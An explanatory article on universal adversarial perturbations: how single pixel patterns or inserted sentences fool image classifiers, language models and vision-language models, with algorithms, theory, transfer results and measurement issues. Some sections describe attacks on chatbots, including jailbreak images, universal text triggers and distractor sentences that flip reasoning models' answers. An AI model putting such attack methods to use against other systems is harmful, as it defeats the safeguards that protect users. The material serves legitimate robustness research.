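# Adversarial text perturbations that work on many inputs: universal triggers, reusable replacements and diversity measures

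## Adversarial examples in images and text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although a person would see no reason for the answer to change. The alteration may be a faint pattern added to a photograph or a different word in a sentence. Attackers usually tailor it to one input, so a pattern that makes a model label one photograph of a pig "airliner" may have no effect on another photograph. Researchers call an alteration universal if it works on many inputs. An attacker can find a universal alteration once, then reuse it or share it. Its existence also suggests that the model has a weakness that doesn't depend on the details of any one input.

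Much of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, computes a score $f_j(x)$ for every possible label $j$, and outputs the label with the highest score. Call that label $y$. The margin is the distance between its score and the runner-up's:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

Suppose a model that sorts film reviews gives one review a score of 2.1 for "positive" and 1.4 for "negative". The margin is 0.7, so an attack succeeds if it raises the negative score by more than 0.7 relative to the positive score. Another review may have a margin of 0.1 or 5, so the same change in scores can change the label of one review but not another. A model that answers multiple-choice questions works the same way, with one score per option. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder when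 there are many labels.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances of adversarial examples to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could generate such inputs efficiently by following a model's gradients. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed that image-recognition networks were vulnerable to them.

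An attacker's search method depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate the gradient of the margin, which is how fast the margin rises or falls as each number in the input changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the scores or just the final label. Even so, according to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build the alteration on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

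### Small shifts in images

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and an attacker can change each number by a tiny amount. The altered image is $x + r$, where $x$ is the original image and $r$ is a list of the same length. Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as finding the smallest $r$ that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range.

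A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows with the total amount of change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so limiting it keeps every pixel close to its original value. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) limited the $\ell_2$ norm to 2,000 for photographs with an average norm of about 50,000, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm to 10 for photographs with an average of about 250. Both limits are roughly 4% of the average image's norm, a change people barely notice.

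Such small shifts work because they add up. For a small $r$, the new margin is approximately

$$m(x + r) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot r$$

and the last term is a sum over every number in the image. If the attacker moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, a hundred thousand negligible contributions can amount to a large drop. Random noise has no such coordination, and most of its contributions cancel. Szegedy and colleagues showed the contrast on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Alterations designed for a given network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, brought that network's accuracy to zero.

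### Insertions and replacements in text

Text has no equivalent of a 4% shift, because an attacker cannot change "movie" very slightly towards another word. Two texts that no reader could tell apart would have to be the same text, as the page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out in the documentation for TextAttack, a software library for running attacks on language models. Attackers on text therefore use looser standards of similarity. Some make changes that look like typing errors, and others try to keep the meaning.

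A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of continuous numbers for each one, called its embedding. The model then computes with these vectors, so an attacker with white-box access can take gradients with respect to them, much as with pixels. But almost every point in the embedding space corresponds to no token, so following the gradient rarely leads to a usable replacement. The attacker has to choose a real token that lies in roughly the right direction and check whether the substitution works.

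Tokens with related meanings tend to have embeddings close together, so many attacks look for synonyms among a word's nearest neighbours. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that these neighbours can include the word's opposite, as with "fast" and "slow". Some attackers therefore adjust the embeddings to move synonyms closer together and merely related words further apart. Others take synonyms from a thesaurus for ordinary English, or from the DrugBank database for biomedical texts.

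The two kinds of change that matter most for reuse are insertions and replacements. An insertion adds tokens and leaves the original ones in place. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) added the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to a problem about coin flips, and the model's answer changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32. A replacement substitutes one token for another, such as "film" for "movie".

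An attacker can insert an irrelevant sentence into practically any text, but a replacement requires a suitable word to replace. "Film" can stand in for "movie" only in texts that mention a movie, and a substitute drug name fits only where the text names a drug. Replacing token $t$ with token $t'$ changes the model's input by the difference between their embeddings, $e_{t'} - e_t$, so the same replacement word shifts the input differently depending on which word it replaces. It is therefore less obvious that a single replacement should work on many texts than that a single perturbation should work on many images.

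Replacements are also more likely to change the correct answer. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on a translation system that changed "Save me it's over 100F" to "Save me it's over 102F", after which the German output gave the temperature as 22C. The translation is plainly wrong, but the attack also changed the meaning of the input, so a rule requiring attacks to preserve meaning would exclude it.

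### Attack success rate

Attacks are usually summarized by their success rate, which is the percentage of texts the model originally classified correctly that the attack causes it to misclassify. Texts the model already got wrong are excluded. TextAttack reports results for an attack based on misspellings, tested on 200 film reviews. The model originally classified 157 correctly, and the attack flipped 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. Only 29 of the 200 reviews were still classified correctly, so accuracy fell from 78.5% to 14.5%.

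Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead report the share of all images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. When a model writes free text, there is no fixed list of labels, so a person or program has to judge whether each response counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined success rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. They argue that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities. Studies differ in their test prompts, their judges and the number of attempts they allow, and some count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts succeeds.

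The number of attempts allowed per text has a large effect on an attack's success rate. If an attacker has a list of twenty words, each of which flips the model's prediction on 10% of texts independently of the others, the chance that all twenty fail on a given text is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attacker who may try the whole list therefore succeeds on about 88% of texts, although each word alone works on only 10%.

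The success rate alone therefore does not show how many different words the attack used. The 45 flipped texts could have come from 45 different words, each used once, or from one word used 45 times, and the rate would be 50% either way. With 45 different words, the attacker may have to run a new search for every new text, and a developer has no short list of words to look out for. If one word flipped all 45 texts, the attacker can insert it into the next text without searching, and the developer can test for that word and perhaps train the model to withstand it.

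Low diversity among the successful words is incomplete evidence that an attack is universal. The list of successes shows which word worked on each text, but typically omits how that word would have done on the others. The direct measure is reusability, the share of texts on which a given word succeeds when the attacker tries it on all of them. Measuring reusability takes many more queries, because every word has to be tested on every text. The central question about low diversity is whether diversity can be used in place of reusability.

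### Other inputs and other models

Researchers use the word "transfer" in two senses. One is transfer across inputs, where the same attack works on many inputs to one model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single perturbation for CaffeNet, an image-recognition network, and added it to 50,000 photographs not used to compute it. The perturbation changed CaffeNet's label for 93.3% of them.

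Transfer across models means that an attack built on one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They altered each test digit separately until one network misclassified all of them, then tested the altered digits on other networks. A network with a different layout but the same training data misclassified 26.2%. A network with the same layout, trained on entirely different digits, misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% under random noise of similar strength. Enlarging the alterations by more than half, to a standard deviation of 0.1, raised the two networks' error rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of that strength still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. Because each digit had its own alteration, the experiment did not test whether one alteration works on many inputs.

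Some attacks on commercial chatbots that accept images transfer between models but typically fail on other images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that build a perturbation for one image on openly available image encoders and then succeed with it against closed systems such as GPT-4o. The same perturbation typically fails when added to a different image. In one example, the perturbation relied on shadows in the original picture that other pictures do not have. Lu and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had reason to stress this weakness, but the older experiments on CaffeNet had a similar result. A perturbation made for one randomly chosen image fooled that network on far fewer other images than a universal perturbation of the same size did.

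A perturbation can also work on many inputs but fail to transfer reliably to other models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images that made a model comply with many different harmful requests, but these images had little or no effect on other models unless the models were very closely related. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) report a similar pattern for text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. On some models a trigger phrase kept working on new requests, but transfer across 13 models was inconsistent.

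Transfer across inputs and transfer across models are independent properties. A perturbation transfers across inputs if one model has the same weakness around many inputs, and across models if two models share a weakness around one input. A perturbation can have both properties. For example, one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks.

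Papers use "universal" in different senses. Meade and colleagues use it for models in their title, while Schaeffer and colleagues use it for inputs. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) combines both senses, describing universal perturbations as misleading "multiple inputs and models". The input sense is the relevant one for reuse.

The cat-fact experiments show both kinds of transfer, one after the other. Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 mathematics questions and set aside 382 that the model DeepSeek V3 already got wrong. A second model then proposed additions to each of the remaining 1,618 questions, with up to 20 attempts per question, and flipped the answers to 574 of them (35%). About 114 of those altered questions also fooled a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. This shows transfer across models only, since each addition was still attached to the question it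 was written for. Checks by hand found that only 60% of the 114 kept their original meaning, and that the model's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55.

From this pool the researchers picked three sentences that did not depend on a particular question and added them to 225 other problems. Two of the sentences multiplied R1's rate of wrong answers by 1.7 and 2.0, and the other had no effect. R1 got 4.5% of the problems wrong with at least one of the three sentences, compared with 1.5% without them. An attacker can add these sentences to any problem, but on R1 they change the outcome for only a few problems in a hundred.

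## One perturbation that fools a classifier on most images

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern of pixel changes that alters a classifier's label for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote the definition that later work on images follows. Write $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label the classifier gives to image $x$, and $\mu$ for the distribution the images come from, such as ordinary photographs. A perturbation $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

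$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi$$

$$\Pr\left[\hat{k}(x) \neq \hat{k}(x+v)\right] \geq 1 - \delta \quad \text{for } x \text{ drawn from } \mu$$

The first condition keeps the perturbation small by limiting its norm to $\xi$. The second requires it to change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability of changing the label is called the fooling rate. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the same $v$ has to change the labels of at least 80% of images.

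Neither threshold has a fixed value. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, point out that no natural cutoff separates a universal perturbation from one that merely works on many images. Even random noise, at the $\ell_2$ limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, changes the label that one network assigns to about 10% of images. For a targeted attack, the second condition becomes $\hat{k}(x+v) = t$ for most images, where $t$ is the chosen label.

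### Building the perturbation one image at a time

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with a set of training images and a perturbation $v$ of zero, then repeats these steps:

1. Take the next image $x_i$ and add the current $v$. If the label has already changed, move on to the next image.
2. If it hasn't, find the smallest extra step that changes it: $\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2$ such that $\hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$.
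3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$. If the result exceeds the norm limit, replace it with the nearest vector that doesn't.
4. At the end of each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached $1-\delta$, and otherwise make another pass.

Computing the exact smallest step is difficult for a neural network, so the researchers used DeepFool, which approximates it by treating the nearby decision boundaries as flat and stepping straight towards the closest one. A decision boundary is the surface on which two labels tie for the highest score. The projection in step 3 scales down the whole vector under the $\ell_2$ norm and clips each entry to the range from $-\xi$ to $\xi$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

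Suppose there are only two images, each described by two numbers. The first image's label changes if its first number rises by 1, and the second's changes if its second number rises by 1. The algorithm first sets $v$ to $(1, 0)$, then adds $(0, 1)$ to get $(1, 1)$, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.41. If the norm limit is 1.5, this vector fools the classifier on both images. If the limit is 1.2, the projection shrinks the vector to about $(0.85, 0.85)$, which fools the classifier on neither, and the next pass must correct it again.

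The example also shows why success on thousands of images is surprising. If each of $n$ images needed a step of length 1 in a direction perpendicular to all the others, a vector that fooled the classifier on all of them would need a norm of $\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 images, that is 100 times the length of the step needed for one image. A small universal perturbation can exist only if many images share directions that fool the classifier. Universal attacks on text have the same requirement, but the search has to choose among real tokens instead of taking small steps.

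### Results on ImageNet

The researchers tested six networks from the mid-2010s on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images and measured its fooling rate on 50,000 others. The rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, and from 82.0% to 90.3% under the $\ell_2$ limit. The rates on the training images were almost the same, so the perturbations had not overfitted to those images.

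With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm still produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Most of the classes it affected can't have had more than one or two images in the training set, and many had none.

The perturbations also worked on other networks, though less well. The table below gives the $\ell_\infty$ fooling rates in percent. Each row is the network used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network under attack.

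| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 93.3 | 74.0 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | 93.7 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 78.9 |

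Transfer is strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. It can also be stronger in one direction than the other. The VGG-16 perturbation fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while the GoogLeNet perturbation fools VGG-16 on 39.2%.

These early fooling rates partly reflect the weaknesses of the first algorithm. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists later methods that optimise the perturbation directly over batches of images and reach about 95% or more on VGG-19 under the same limit. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) raised this to 97.8% and also attacked vision transformers, which don't use the convolutional filters of older networks. Perturbations computed on three transformers fooled those same transformers on 83% to 93% of images, but perturbations computed on any other network transferred poorly, fooling them on at most 37%.

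Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked at which wrong labels the images received. They drew a graph with an arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ if most images of class $i$ ended up with label $j$. The graph for GoogLeNet split into separate groups, and in each group most arrows led to a single label. The researchers did not choose these dominant labels, since the algorithm only requires that the label change. They suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many images.

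One defence is to train the network on perturbed images. The researchers computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round of the same procedure the rate was 80.0%, and no later round brought it below 76.2%. The retrained network also made slightly more mistakes on unaltered images.

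### Many perturbations for one network

The defence failed partly because a network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated five for GoogLeNet by changing the order of the training images, which changes the algorithm's result. They compared each pair by the normalised inner product, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. No pair exceeded 0.1, so the angle between any two perturbations was at least 84 degrees.

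The algorithm produced these five vectors from the same images, visited in a different order each time. Each vector fools the classifier on most inputs, but their pixel changes have little in common. An attacker could therefore use a different universal perturbation for every image, and a test based on a lack of variety could miss that they are universal.

Researchers dispute whether the five perturbations are really different. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves noted that they look alike to a human viewer. Park and colleagues doubt that a pixel-by-pixel inner product is the right way to compare them. They generated several perturbations towards the class "feline" from different starting points, and all had visibly similar patterns. Penalising similarity inside the network mostly rearranged those patterns. Perturbations against a network trained to distinguish species were more varied,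 with the outline of a chicken in one and the neck of an ostrich in another.

In the same paper, Park and colleagues also found that universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, whereas perturbations tailored to one image fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. If a faint bird's head works in several positions, two copies in different places can have an inner product misleadingly close to zero, even though the network responds to the same thing in both. But perturbations that look similar aren't interchangeable for a defender, since training on ten of them left the network vulnerable to an eleventh. The number of distinct universal perturbations therefore depends on whether one counts pixel patterns or the features a network detects in them.

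Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that training on perturbations computed in advance protects a network only against those perturbations. Later methods compute new ones during training, which one group reported takes 20 times as much computation as ordinary training. Others reduce the computation by updating the network and the perturbation together.

### Shared directions in the decision boundary

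To explain why universal perturbations work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first compared them with other vectors of the same size. At an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000, their perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise fooled it on 10%. The average training image and the sum of the perturbations tailored to each training image also did far worse than the universal perturbation when scaled to that norm.

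Random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image. In theory, this is $\sqrt{d}$ times the norm of the smallest perturbation tailored to that image, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Each image has about 150,000 values, so the smallest tailored perturbation should have a norm of roughly 50. A universal perturbation has a norm of about 2,000, which is about 40 times that of the tailored perturbation but only a tenth of that of the noise. If the decision boundaries near different images were oriented in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would be about as large as the noise.

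The researchers then measured how the boundaries face. For each image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that changes its label. This vector runs from the image to the nearest point on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle, so it is a normal to the boundary. The researchers scaled each normal to length 1 and placed the results side by side as the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \; \cdots \; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

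The singular values of $N$ measure how strongly its columns, the normals, line up along a series of perpendicular directions, from the most shared to the least. If all the normals were parallel, as they are for a linear classifier with two classes, only one singular value would be above zero. Unrelated normals would give values that decline slowly. For CaffeNet, the values fell much faster than for a matrix of random columns, so most normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images.

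To test whether this subspace matters, the researchers combined the first 100 singular vectors at random into a vector of norm 2,000 and added it to images not used in the calculation. It fooled CaffeNet on 38% of them. That is nearly four times the rate for random noise, so the shared directions clearly help, but it is less than half the algorithm's rate. The researchers attribute the gap to the algorithm's choice of the best direction within the subspace. Their next paper found that the subspace of normals also did not fully describe the weakness.

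### Flat and curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved two theorems about when small universal perturbations must exist. Both assume that every image is the same distance from its decision boundary, and use that distance as the unit of length.

The first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat. Suppose the normals lie almost entirely within a subspace of $s$ dimensions, so that each keeps at least a share $1-\eta$ of its length when projected onto it. Then there is a vector $v$ such that either $x+v$ or $x-v$ gets a new label for at least $1-\delta$ of images, and its norm is at most

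$$\|v\|_2 \leq \frac{\sqrt{e\,s}}{\delta(1-\eta)}$$

The proof uses a random vector $v$ from the subspace. Its component along any one normal is typically about $1/\sqrt{s}$ of its length, so a norm of the order of $\sqrt{s}$ is enough to reach a boundary one unit away. If a random vector fools the classifier on a share $1-\delta$ of images on average, at least one vector must fool it on at least that share.

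The theorem explains linear classifiers well, but only partly explains deep networks. It guarantees a direction, but doesn't guarantee that a single vector along it fools most images. With two equally common classes and a flat boundary between them, adding $v$ pushes one class across and the other further away, so it fools only half the images. The bound is also loose. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, $s$ is 999, and a fooling rate of 85% gives a norm of up to about 350. That is only slightly below the roughly 390 that random noise requires, whereas the perturbation found for CaffeNet had a norm of about 40. For deep networks, $s$ is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the bound even looser.

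The second theorem allows the boundary to curve. The curvature is positive if the boundary bends around the image, like the inside of a bowl. For example, suppose the region with the image's label is a disc of radius 50, and the image is inside it, one unit from the edge. Moving the image at a right angle to the shortest route out takes it outside the disc after about 10 units, whereas the same movement would never cross a flat boundary. Moving in the opposite direction also works, because the disc curves around the image on both sides.

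Now suppose there is a subspace of $s$ dimensions in which most directions have curvature of at least $\kappa$ for nearly every image, and let $\beta$ be the chance that a random direction in it doesn't. The theorem guarantees a perturbation with a fooling rate of at least $1-\delta-\beta$ and a norm of at most

$$\|v\|_2 \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{s}}\;\frac{1}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

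The first term accounts for random directions that tilt away from the boundary, which matter less as $s$ grows. The second is the length of the sideways movement. Higher curvature makes both terms smaller. The theorem makes no assumptions about the normals and guarantees a single fixed vector, so it applies to universal perturbations as defined.

The researchers checked the assumption on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. They averaged the curvature of the boundary around 100 training images and kept the directions with the highest average. The boundary around new images was also positively curved in these directions. They then drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions and scaled them to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new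 images. The original algorithm achieves a comparable rate but needs at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

The algorithm also finds curved directions, although it isn't designed to. In cross-sections of CaffeNet's and LeNet's decision boundaries, the boundary was strongly curved along the universal perturbations and nearly flat along random directions. Almost any vector in the curved subspace works as a universal perturbation, which explains why one network has so many of them and why training against ten leaves others available. LeNet and a second network shared some of these directions, which would explain why perturbations transfer between models.

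Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that the boundaries between classes are largely linear. They removed the non-linear steps from a network, which leaves a single matrix, and used that matrix to compute a perturbation for each class without any training images. On five ImageNet networks, the average fooling rates were between 34% and 52%, against 8% to 10% for random noise, though the attacker has to know the class of each image. For VGG-16 the average was 46%, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

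Gupta and colleagues also fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of digit classes in a small network. In 38 of 81 cases, the fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is limited evidence against the curvature explanation, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found boundaries that are flat in most directions and curved in a few, and a flat surface can fit such a boundary well overall. The digit network is also much simpler than the networks trained on photographs.

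Their other experiment supports the idea of shared directions. Random vectors from the space spanned by the first five singular vectors of the tailored perturbations fooled the digit network on 36% of images. The researchers then trained a network on adversarial examples generated during training. The singular values of its tailored perturbations fell more slowly, and random vectors chosen the same way fooled it on only 1.7% of images. Shared directions are therefore avoidable in image classifiers, at least on a task this simple.

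### Singular vectors of hidden layers

The weakness can also be studied without reference to decision boundaries. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a perturbation that disturbs one of these hidden layers as much as possible. If $h(x)$ is the output of the layer, then for a small perturbation

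$$h(x+v) - h(x) \approx J(x)\,v$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how quickly each output changes with each pixel value. To find one perturbation for many images, they maximised the total disturbance over a batch:

$$\sum_j \|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p = \xi$$

With both norms set to $\ell_2$, the solution is the leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one matrix. Khrulkov and Oseledets used $\ell_\infty$ for the perturbation, to match the usual limit, and $q = 10$ for the layer. They solved the problem by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the stacked matrix and its transpose, which avoids storing the matrix itself, which would take about 30 terabytes.

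From 64 images, the method produced a perturbation that fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 images. With 16 images, the rate was 56%. The original algorithm needed around 3,000 images to reach a similar rate. The best rates from 64 images were 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. The VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than the one made for VGG-16 did.

The perturbations resembled patterns of edges, and the best ones came from layers near the input. Early layers detect edges in much the same way across different networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore suggest that the perturbation floods the network with false edges, which would explain both kinds of transfer. The theory is incomplete, because a larger disturbance in a layer doesn't reliably change more labels. Later layers must also pass the disturbance on. One layer of VGG-19 had a singular value almost four times that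 of the best layer, but its fooling rate was 52%, compared with 60% for the best layer. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method by limiting how many values in the image may change.

### The perturbation as a dominant feature

The explanations so far treat the perturbation as a change made to the image. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) instead treat the image as noise added to the perturbation. They gave a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 labels each time. They then measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

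They first tried the method on ordinary photographs, adding together the two in each of 1,000 pairs. In 445 cases, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two originals. In 96% of those cases, the label was that of the photograph with the higher correlation, so the correlation is a reasonable measure of which part dominates.

Next they tested a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 output "sea lion". The scores for the perturbed image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the original photograph, even though a person would still easily recognize the photograph. When they added moderate random noise instead, the correlation with the original photograph's scores was 0.91.

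The effect was weaker for untargeted universal perturbations and reversed for perturbations tailored to one image. A tailored perturbation's own scores had little correlation with the final scores, and the photograph still dominated the final scores as a whole, although the top label was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tailored perturbation works only in combination with its image, while a universal one contains features of its own.

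If the images are only noise, it shouldn't matter much which ones the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet training images with photographs from three unrelated collections, and the fooling rates hardly fell. This is better evidence than the correlations, which the main paper illustrates with one photograph and one target label. But plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble real photographs and can't be just any noise.

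The labels that networks give to perturbed images fit this explanation. Ye and colleagues found that their perturbation caused VGG-16 to label 93% of all images "brain coral", compared with about 0.1% for any one class before the attack. VGG-16 also gave that label to the perturbation on its own. In all nine networks they tested, the most common label for perturbed images matched the label for the perturbation alone, although on AlexNet only 35% of images received that label.

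Ye and colleagues connect this with neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained networks to represent all images of a class almost identically. One perturbation might then work on a whole class. In support, they found that reducing the training set from 50 images per class to one lowered the fooling rate by less than a percentage point. However, neural collapse explains reuse within a class better than reuse across classes, because the representations of different classes stay distinct.

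Park and colleagues compared targeted universal perturbations with tailored ones on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, using the same optimisation method for both. They cut random patches out of the universal perturbations and tested each patch alone. The patches that worked best had content that a person could recognise as the target, such as a bird's head. Patches of tailored perturbations had no recognisable content.

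They then asked how much the perturbations have in common with the features a network uses to classify normal images. They perturbed each training image towards a random class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the result. A picture of a dog with a "bird" perturbation was labelled "bird", so the network could learn about the labels only from the perturbations. With perturbations tailored to single images, the new network classified 74.5% of normal test images correctly. Accuracy fell quickly as each perturbation had to work on more images, to 57.1% for pairs, 34.3% for groups of 16 and 23.2% for universal perturbations. Guessing would give 10%.

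Making a perturbation work on several images changes what it contains, rather than just dividing its permitted size among them. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the size of the tailored perturbations. Accuracy was 76.6%, well above the 57.1% for full-sized perturbations shared by two images. A shared perturbation is easier for people to recognise but captures less of what networks use to classify images.

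### Where the explanations conflict

The geometric explanations attribute the weakness to the classifier's decision boundaries around the images, and the feature explanation to the content of the perturbation. Both predict that one perturbation can fool the classifier on many images, so high fooling rates aren't evidence for one over the other.

The dominant labels support the explanation based on features. The curvature theorem guarantees that labels will change, but it doesn't predict the new labels, so it can't explain why 93% of images should be classified as brain coral. The experiment with random vectors supports the geometric explanation. Almost any vector from the curved subspace fooled LeNet, and random mixtures of directions seem unlikely to each contain a strong feature of some class. But that experiment used a small network with ten classes, and the corresponding test on CaffeNet,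 which used normals instead of curvature, reached a fooling rate of only 38%.

Comparing the fooling rates and resulting labels for $v$ and $-v$ on the same network would help distinguish the two explanations. If the boundary curves around the image on both sides, subtracting $v$ should fool the network about as often as adding it. If $v$ works because it contains a sea lion, subtracting it should not make the network label more images as sea lions, though it might cause other errors.

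The papers also seem to disagree about transfer between models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal", while Park and colleagues find that universal perturbations transfer less well than tailored ones. Much of the difference comes from what counts as success, because a perturbation can disrupt a second network without that network detecting the intended feature. The sea lion perturbation that Zhang and colleagues computed on VGG-16 changed 83% of labels on VGG-19, but only 14% became "sea lion". On ResNet-152 it changed 37% of labels, and almost none became "sea lion".

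Curved directions and dominant features may also be two descriptions of the same thing. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, Jetley and colleagues argued in 2018 that universal perturbations use highly curved directions to imitate the features of a class. They also reportedly found that a network's accuracy and its vulnerability depend on the same directions, so removing the vulnerability would also reduce accuracy. The main remaining disagreement is over cause, since Zhang and colleagues hold that strong features are enough to explain universal perturbations without curvature.

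### Universal perturbations for vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to models that process images and text together. Many of these rely on CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption matching representations. An encoder has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker has to replace the second condition in the definition. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) looks for a perturbation that maximizes the average difference between the representations of $x$ and $x+v$ over many images.

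They compute it on a collection of up to 64 encoders. To save time, each step uses only a few of them, chosen mainly because the perturbation currently works worst on them and partly because they have rarely been used. The perturbation also works on images from other datasets, on encoders outside the collection, and on larger models that use such encoders to caption images or answer questions about them. It works better when the collection has more encoders. The $\ell_\infty$ limit was 12 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, slightly above the 10 used for the early classifiers.

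Universal attacks still transfer unevenly between vision-language models. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) tests them on models that match images with captions. On one retrieval measure, an attack computed on the model X-VLM succeeded 95% of the time on X-VLM itself and between 23% and 52% of the time on five others. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes transfer as limited in some settings, particularly when the perturbation must be very small.

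Lu and colleagues' method for commercial models pushes any image towards a chosen target picture, such as a cat, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16 on the perturbation. On images not used to build the perturbation, its success rate was 23.7 percentage points above the best earlier universal method on GPT-4o and 19.9 points above on Gemini 2.0, both now older models.

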